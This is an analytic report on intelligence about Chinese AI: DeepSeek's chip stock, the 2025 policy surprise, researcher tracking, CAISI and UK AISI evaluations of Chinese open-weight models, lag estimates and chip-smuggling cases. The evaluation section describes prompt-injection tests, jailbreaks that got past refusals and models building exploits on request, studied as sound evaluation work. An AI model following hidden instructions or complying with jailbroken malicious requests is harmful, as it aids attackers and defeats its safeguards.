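In January 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The estimate was for about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and a remainder that seems to have been mainly the weakened H20s, though some people repeated it as 50,000 H100s. If the other 30,000 were all H20s, the total would be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, using the conversion in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. It is unclear how many of the H20s DeepSeek already had and how many were on order.

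The V3 paper does not contradict this estimate. A company can own tens of thousands of chips and train one model on 2,048 of them, while using the rest to run experiments, serve users or, in this case, trade shares for High-Flyer. Zegart and Johnston report that experts put V3's true computing cost at closer to half a billion dollars. Patel and colleagues give a similar figure, "well higher" than $500 million, but for DeepSeek's hardware spending over its whole history, not for one model. They put the total cost of the servers at $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run them.

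Patel and colleagues state their estimate of 50,000 chips as a belief and refer readers to a model that they sell. Some public evidence fits the estimate. DeepSeek's job adverts promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips, though recruiters exaggerate. The company's founder had also said publicly, in a remark Fist quoted to Congress, that its problem "has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips". But this remark fits a company with 10,000 H100-equivalents just as well as one with 25,000 that wanted several times more. Purchase records would settle the matter, but satellite images probably would not, because DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer and keeps them in more than one place.

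### What surprised officials

The Trump administration had been in office for a week when the market fell. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) described it as surprised, much as investors were. On 29 January, Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reported that Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says". R1's weights were public by then, so the government could have answered the question by running the model.

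Anne Neuberger, who had handled emerging technology at the White House under President Biden, argued in PBS's *What Does China’s DeepSeek AI Mean For U.S. National Security?* (2025) that having the best AI is not enough if a rival's is cheaper to run.

The clearest account came from Katrina Mulligan, who worked on OpenAI's ties with the military and intelligence agencies. She told a conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials, some from the National Security Council, before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 appeared five months later. The Washington Times (2025) quotes her as saying that OpenAI had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to catch up. Officials therefore had an accurate forecast of when someone would match o1, but apparently assumed it would be an American company.

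Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that DeepSeek overturned an assumption among American policymakers that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. They compare the shock to Sputnik, which surprised Americans because a supposedly backward country had launched a satellite first.

Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford, said on a Hoover Institution podcast (2025) that DeepSeek surprised the CIA but none of the university's AI faculty, who had followed the company for a couple of years. She did not explain how she knew this about the CIA, and no public document shows what the agency had expected.

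### Was it a failure of collection, of analysis, or neither?

If collection failed, the agencies lacked facts that DeepSeek was keeping secret at the time, such as the size of its chip stock, the computing power behind R1 and the planned release date. Michael Kuiken, a member of the congressional commission on China, said in May 2025 that he assumed the country's best AI was "behind the curtain", The Washington Times reported. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave this reading its strongest official support in July, when he told the newspaper that the intelligence agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough. But Ellis was describing a long-standing habit and did not say what the CIA had known about DeepSeek. His remark also suited new leaders who were promising to change the agency.

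Analysts could have foreseen R1 without secret information, which weakens the case that collection failed. Classified records could still support that case if they showed that the agencies had not asked anyone to collect on DeepSeek before December 2024, and that no source had reported on its chip purchases or on R1's early results. Even then, a few hours reading the company's papers would have made up for much of the failure.

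The case for a failure of analysis rests on those papers. By June 2024 DeepSeek had released three strong open models in six months and claimed that the latest came close to GPT-4 Turbo at programming. Unlike an office lease, that record would have put the company on a short list without hindsight. Analysts also had to know how American models compared, and agencies focused on foreign countries are badly placed to find out. Condoleezza Rice and Zegart argue in a Fox News essay that the agencies never developed a robust ability to compare American technology with that of other countries. According to The Cipher Brief, analysts must clear heavy bureaucratic hurdles before contacting an American company, because the agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection.

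A good analysis can also fail to reach anyone who acts on it. Langan Riekhof and Lin list reasons why leaders are surprised by things they have been told: the warning came too early, it seemed unlikely, something else was more urgent, or it did not fit what they wanted to do. All are plausible during a change of administration. Determining who failed would require seeing the finished reports from 2024. The analysts failed if no report assessed DeepSeek, whose papers were free to download, and senior officials failed if they ignored a report that did.

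Patel and colleagues argue that nothing unusual happened. SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months. V3 matched GPT-4o, but OpenAI had released that model in May 2024, and developers constantly find ways to get the same result from less computing power. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls fourfold a year, and a more optimistic estimate of tenfold from Anthropic's chief executive. They also point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, with better scores on the few tests Google reported, and that hardly anyone panicked.

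The trend does not explain everything. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, five months before V3. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, five months of progress would cut the chip-hours needed by a factor of 1.8, and if it improves tenfold, by a factor of 2.6. V3 needed one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Llama. Llama may have been an inefficient model to compare with, since Meta chose not to use a mixture of experts. Even so, Patel and colleagues concede that DeepSeek was the first to reach that combination of cost and capability. A trend line also can't predict which country will reach a given level first, and Mulligan says that is what her company got wrong.

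An estimate written before December 2024 could vindicate this third reading. If it gave a serious chance that a Chinese laboratory would match o1 within six months, the agencies did their job, and officials were surprised because of inattention after all.

On the public record, poor analysis or inattention best explains the surprise about the models, and poor collection may explain the uncertainty about the chips. The assumption that export controls would keep Chinese developers well behind seems to have made published evidence easy to discount, much as an assumption about uranium led CIA analysts to set aside the calcium shipments of 1947. Rice and Zegart call the episode a near miss because they doubt that it will give China a lasting advantage. It mainly embarrassed Washington, and another week's notice would have done little to reduce the losses of Nvidia's shareholders.

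### Tracking DeepSeek's researchers

The papers also named the people who did the work. Zegart and Johnston listed all 223 people credited on the five papers they regard as DeepSeek's foundational ones, from the January 2024 paper to the R1 paper. In February 2025 they looked each person up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic research. It had profiles for 211 of them and, for 201, the universities, companies or institutes they had given as affiliations in their publications. By putting these in date order, they could reconstruct careers, including moves between China and the United States. In June 2026 they published an update through the Hoover Institution that added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

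| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliations only in China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

In the first study, 197 of the 201 authors had at least one Chinese affiliation. Of the 49 with American ties, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train leading AI researchers without sending them abroad, and that export controls cannot address this. They also dispute the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with novices. Its authors had a median of 249 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1. However, the median DeepSeek author had slightly more papers with a solid number of citations.

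These numbers are less precise than they look. OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications, so someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing anything would appear never to have left China. It can also mix up people who share a name, a serious problem with common Chinese names. The 2025 study lists some DeepSeek authors as currently affiliated with Boston Children's Hospital and the American arm of Otsuka, a drug company. Some of these people are probably namesakes, though Zegart sees the medical links as a sign that DeepSeek hired from many fields. The study also describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, which does not match the usual account of his career.

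The update gives another reason for caution. Thirty-one people appear on all five of the original papers and 31 on all seven, so they should be the same people. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations were listed as having worked only in China, compared with 10 of 31 in 2026. At least four people would have had to go abroad in little more than a year to explain the change, so corrections or new errors in the catalogue are a likelier explanation. Unrecorded degrees make the China-only share too high, while confusing researchers with namesakes makes it too low. "About half" is therefore a reasonable summary, but the fall from 55% to 54% is not meaningful. Confusion with namesakes also adds citations, which weakens the argument that DeepSeek's staff were unusually experienced.

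Even imperfect author lists are useful to an intelligence service. The V3 paper lists 197 authors by role, including 148 in research and engineering and 30 in data labelling. Patel and colleagues had estimated DeepSeek's whole staff at about 150, so the author list may have been a better headcount, though it could include people who had left. The R1 paper names 18 "core contributors". Four of them were also core contributors to Coder-V2 and appear on all five papers. To anticipate what DeepSeek would do next, a service could watch whether those four kept publishing, changed employers or stopped attending conferences.

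People with foreign ties also matter because former colleagues and supervisors abroad know them. The 49 in the first study had links to 65 American institutions in 26 states, and Zegart and Johnston note that no single institution could see how large the exchange was. A national agency could have worked out its size from public records, as Zegart and Johnston did.

Beijing's reported travel limits on leading AI staff, including DeepSeek's, have since given foreign services fewer chances to approach these people and foreign researchers fewer chances to hear at conferences what they are working on. The limits do little to conceal their names, which DeepSeek was still publishing in its V4 paper that April. A list of who needs permission to travel would also be valuable to a foreign service, because it would show whom Beijing considers hardest to replace.

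### Was anyone better prepared in 2026?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and this time people were waiting for it. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) called the model "long-awaited". The market reaction was muted, and a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald explained that investors had grown used to cheap and capable Chinese models, whereas analysts had called the 2025 releases a "black swan".

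V4 was an easier test, however. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged that it clearly lagged behind the leading American models and might not even beat its Chinese rivals. Investors may have stayed calm because there was less to worry about. R1 had also led some people to expect another shock, so they overestimated V4, whereas R1 had been underestimated.

Some evidence suggests that American agencies were paying closer attention to DeepSeek's hardware. Unlike the V3 paper, the V4 paper does not identify the chips DeepSeek used to train the model. American officials asserted that they were smuggled Nvidia Blackwells, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the officials were right, someone had collected information that DeepSeek no longer published.

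Outsiders noticed the next model before DeepSeek announced it. On 28 October 2026, 凤凰网's *下一波果然是大的，DeepSeek V5大模型已现身官方代码库* (2026) reported that the names V5, V5-open and V5-next had appeared in the company's public code. They were placeholders that would let DeepSeek turn on the model from its servers without updating users' software. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported this in English the next day. The code showed that DeepSeek was preparing a release but gave no date. A week later, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report of this plan, which was based on industry sources. Such reports are only leads, and a plan to train on Huawei chips does not prove that DeepSeek can do it.

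Version numbers can also mislead analysts. The news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released on 17 September, had an entirely new architecture. An analyst waiting for V5 might have treated it as a minor update.

DeepSeek was also no longer the only Chinese company that mattered. In July 2025 another start-up, Moonshot, released an open-weight model called Kimi K2 just before OpenAI delayed one of its own. OpenAI cited safety testing, but The Washington Times reports that some observers saw the Chinese release as part of the reason. In 2026 several Chinese companies released strong models within a short period, after months in which the leading American companies had seemed comfortably ahead. Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* describes these releases as another challenge to Washington's approach. By the time V4 came out, Moonshot and a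 third company, Zhipu, had models that performed about as well as V4 Pro on most public tests and cost less to use. An agency that had responded to the surprise of 2025 by watching DeepSeek more closely would have been following only one of at least three comparable developers.

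## Testing the Chinese models that are released

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, foreign governments can run the model as often as they like on their own machines, and outsiders can repeat their tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for testing such models. CAISI published at least six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. In the best known, it estimated that China's leading model was about eight months behind the American frontier. Other estimates range from about two to ten months.

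### What a tester can do with the weights

To evaluate GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), CAISI downloaded the weights from a public site and ran them on cloud servers. It avoided Z.ai's online service, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Avoiding the developer's service prevents the developer from seeing the test questions and training its next model on them, or from substituting a different model halfway through. But testers who set a model up badly will underrate it. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, for example, were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests.

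Capability tests are mostly exam questions with known answers, or programming tasks that a computer can grade. To test security, CAISI gives the model a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, hides a malicious instruction in one of them, and checks whether the model follows it. CAISI also asks the model for help with crimes, first plainly and then with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past its refusals. To measure censorship, CAISI counts how often the model's answers repeat false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

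The weights also reveal a model's exact size. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026, has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, storing them would take the memory of 22 Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model would take more. This gives a rough idea of what an army or a company would need to run its own copy. Training cost is harder to infer because, as with DeepSeek's V3, the weights do not show how much text the developer used. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving its July model, K3, more training, so the release isn't evidence of a second run from scratch, and an analyst who assumed one could count the spending on K3 twice.

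### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI began with DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three of the company's models with four American ones, including models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest leads in software engineering and cybersecurity, and that DeepSeek's models cost more to use. NIST (2025) reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though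 still behind the leading American ones.

The eight-month figure comes from tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The company's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In June, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found that it was well below even Opus 4.6 on one private programming test.

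The table gives CAISI's percentage scores for both Chinese models and three American ones. In PortBench, the private test, a model has to rewrite a program in another language.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine) | – | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
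| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44 | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 74 | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 95 |

Anyone who tested only mathematics would wrongly conclude that China had caught up. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the mathematics test, but that test is too easy to separate them. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 got little more than a third of Mythos Preview's score.

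None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software, without saying that the purpose was criminal.

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They could run only a few hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The top American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none.

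K3 did better against a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. But the network had no defenders, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms.

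Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, worried testers more. Z.ai considered it so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others who ran the model also found it strong at cyberattacks. Irregular, a security research firm, saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled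 tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Doubts about the method

CAISI belongs to the department that enforces America's chip export controls, so it has an institutional interest in showing that China is behind. It chose its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, which guards against picking tests that favour American models. It has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. It found that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on most tests, reversing its 2025 finding about DeepSeek.

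CAISI's handling of safeguards is more open to criticism. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, it measured American models' capability with their outer safety filters off, then measured their safety with the filters on. Both choices favor the American models. CAISI explains that it wants to measure maximum capability, and that anyone who runs a downloaded Chinese model gets no outer filters. These are good reasons if the question is what each country's developers can build. But ordinary customers can't buy the unfiltered American models, so the capability scores overstate the gap between the products people can use. The safety scores apply to a downloaded Chinese model and not necessarily to the same model on its developer's website.

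PortBench is harder for outsiders to check because CAISI has not published the questions, but secrecy helps prevent developers from training on them, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also puts open-weight models further behind on private tests (8–10 months) than on public ones (4–6 months).

Private tests do not always favour the American model, though. According to *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, the earlier GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on ten private break-in scenarios, some based on flaws the testers had found themselves. Z.ai had allegedly trained GLM-5.1 partly on Opus 4.6's answers. If so, its scores may overstate what the company could have achieved on its own, but they are still a fair guide to what the model can do.

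### How many months behind?

To calculate a lag, analysts put all the models on one scale, find the first American model that scored as high as the Chinese one, and count the time between the two releases. CAISI takes its scale from school testing. It treats models as students and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e*^(*difficulty − ability*)*)*

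It then converts ability into points, with every 400 extra points multiplying the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds on any given task. If V4 had an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's margin of error for V4 was 28 points, or about two weeks of progress, given that American models had gained roughly 460 points in the eight months since GPT-5. The choice of tests affects the estimate far more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that V4 was only 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm. That is almost six months less than CAISI's estimate.

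| Estimate | Model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks, some private | 8 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks, some private | 6 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 |
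| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | 4 (average) |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 2 at release of the weights |

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind by counting the time since OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the American model GLM-5.2 most resembled. UK AISI gave a range because its results differed between short hacking tasks and long attacks on networks. It also found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI and Barry, used two indexes from the same group and found a larger gap in hacking than in general ability.

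The estimated lag also depends on which dates analysts use. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which the firm designed for comparisons over time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts 64 days from Fable 5.1's release to 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Counting to 23 October, when Moonshot announced the model, gives 52 days. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the best one then matched a model released 93 days earlier. Anthropic had by then released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337.

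Kimi's place on the Intelligence Index changed just as fast. Franzen reported that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates the lag from the length of tasks that models can finish, using data from the research group METR. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and their limit was doubling every 5.5 months:

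*log₂ 1.74 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months*

That is how long ago closed models were at the open models' current level. The open models' limit was doubling every 3.9 months, and at that pace they would reach the closed models' current level in about 3.1 months.

The lag can disappear when only models of similar price are compared. CAISI looked for an American model that cost about as much per token as V4 without being much weaker, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 749 points to V4's 800, with overlapping margins of error. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index, at 60% of the price.

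All these estimates compare products, while governments usually want to compare laboratories. The two are related by how long each developer keeps a finished model to itself:

*lag between laboratories = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay*

If a Chinese model is released six months after its American equivalent, but the American company waited four months to release its model and the Chinese company waited one, the real lag is nine months. Outsiders rarely know either delay. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a comparison of models on general sale would have left it out. CAISI's chart for V4 covered only publicly released models, but its results for GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview.

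The lag of open-weight models is also not quite the same as China's. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without publishing its weights. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that the company claimed the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If that is true, China's best model may be closer to the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the claim comes from the company selling it. Ahmed (2026), however, suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to nine months because of export controls, its still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

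For 2026, a lag of roughly four to eight months in general ability is easier to defend than a lag of two or three, because the longer estimates rely more on questions that developers could not have trained on. In hacking, which worries governments most, estimates from three groups of testers fall between four and seven months.

### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on the use of Chinese models in America. Over seven months, they reviewed companies' internal evaluations and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

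Evidence from three companies can explain why firms choose these models, but not how many do. The committees acknowledge that much of the use is hard to track, since anyone can download a model, adapt it and put it into another product under a new name. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but downloads are an imperfect measure of use because one download can serve millions of users or none.

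The committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. They also cite public reports that someone used a Chinese-made hacking tool, running on a DeepSeek model, to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. The case shows that criminals can use such models, but not that DeepSeek designed its model to help them.

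The report is a work of advocacy. The chairmen begin by comparing Chinese AI with Huawei's telephone equipment, and their recommendations include building an American alternative. They write that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. They base this partly on an unnamed American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The description of the developer fits Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's estimate for the same model is 6–7 months. The committees may have stronger evidence in a classified annex, but outsiders can't check it.

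### What a release leaves out

Moonshot limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot had therefore measured a more dangerous version than the one it released. A foreign tester could retrain the public model on hacking material to see how much of the skill comes back, but could not be sure of recovering all of it.

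Testing public models also doesn't reveal military versions. The Chinese army can download the same weights as everyone else, or ask a developer for something better, and train the model on its own data without changing the public copy. One annex to the House report concerns Zhipu and the army's Cyberspace Force, a connection that no benchmark could detect. Testers can train a copy for military work themselves and measure its performance, which would show what such a version could achieve but not whether one exists.

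Governments may also lose access to the weights. The House committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. Testers can still query a closed model through its developer's servers, but the developer can read their questions, block their accounts or give foreigners a weaker version.

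## Intelligence in the enforcement of AI chip export controls

Officials who enforce American export controls need more specific intelligence than analysts who estimate China's total computing power. They decide whether to license individual sales, stop individual shipments or charge individual people, and they may later have to prove in court that they were right.

### What American companies may sell to China

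In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, which it would refuse by default. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed under the limits. BIS tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a faster version of the H100, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. BIS wrote the change into its rules in January 2026.

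The new limit is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, according to JD Supra. This is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 or H200 scores about 16,000. At the end of 2026, American companies may sell China the H200, AMD's MI325X and anything slower, if BIS approves each application. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) adds that an independent American laboratory must test the chips first, and that BIS still presumes it will deny requests to re-export them to China from a third country.

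These sales may have stopped for now. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but did not explain why, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the previous quarter.

On 19 November 2026 BIS extended the controls to two common ways around them. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer qualifies as American. They also need one if they know that a data centre in any country will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold for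 significant computing power as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. That many chips draw little more than a megawatt, far less than satellite analysts can reliably detect, so BIS will have to rely on customer records or informants.

### Operation Gatekeeper

On the day of the H200 announcement, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a ring that had sent or tried to send at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty. The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court documents.

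In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips, from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that an American customer would use them, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong without being stopped.

Hsu's next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that wanted 300 baseboards for $55.6 million. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. This time he named a Thai AI company as the user. Anyone who could see both transfers had better evidence than Lenovo of who was buying the chips. BIS agents detained the chips in Atlanta in February, when Hsu tried to export them.

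The smugglers moved the work to warehouses around New York, where, according to prosecutors, Gong directed workers through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. The workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", a fake brand. They declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably on their way to China. Investigators found five shipments that had gone through the warehouses.

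In early May 2025 someone told BIS agents about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later an undercover agent spoke to workers there, and soon afterwards BIS quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them. A person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return them, and Yuan allegedly organised a team to inspect the goods first, while agents watched on camera. The money went into a government account. When three lorries came for the chips the next day, agents detained the goods. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, puts the value of all the chips seized in the operation at more than $50 million.

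The investigation seems to have depended heavily on that tip. The first shipment had passed because its paperwork all looked ordinary and showed an American buyer collecting goods from an American warehouse. Even the seizure in Atlanta only changed the route. The documents also mention people prosecutors did not charge, including a seller in Massachusetts who had supplied some of the pallets in New Jersey.

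About 7,000 chips are far too few to train a frontier model. But Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that quantities like these could go to research institutes or military users, who need smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes this, saying China has more than enough domestic chips for its army.

The cases that followed in 2026 were larger or involved newer chips.

| Case | Alleged goods | What prosecutors describe | Position when reported |
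|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, Texas | $160 million of H100s and H200s | Shell buyer, false labels, transit through Singapore and Canada | One man and his company pleaded guilty, two men pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro, United States | $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers | Diversion to China | One guilty plea; a Super Micro co-founder denies the charges |
| Lui, California | Over $300 million of servers | False paperwork and third countries | Arrested in October 2026 |
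| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers | Illegal sales to Chinese customers, with an Nvidia manager as the "central figure" | Nine people charged in August 2026 |

Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports on the largest case. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official said the defendant in the Californian case had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government itself. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) summarises the Financial Times's reporting on the Taiwanese case, the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports.

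### Where intelligence enters

Most of what BIS knows about a licence application comes from the companies that want the sale. Intelligence can reveal who really owns the buyer, whether the buyer works for the army, and whether the named user exists. Companies asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries read "Approved, not shipped", so the records do not show how many arrived. At about $23,000 a chip, the price Hsu paid, the $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported for one quarter would amount to roughly 100,000 chips.

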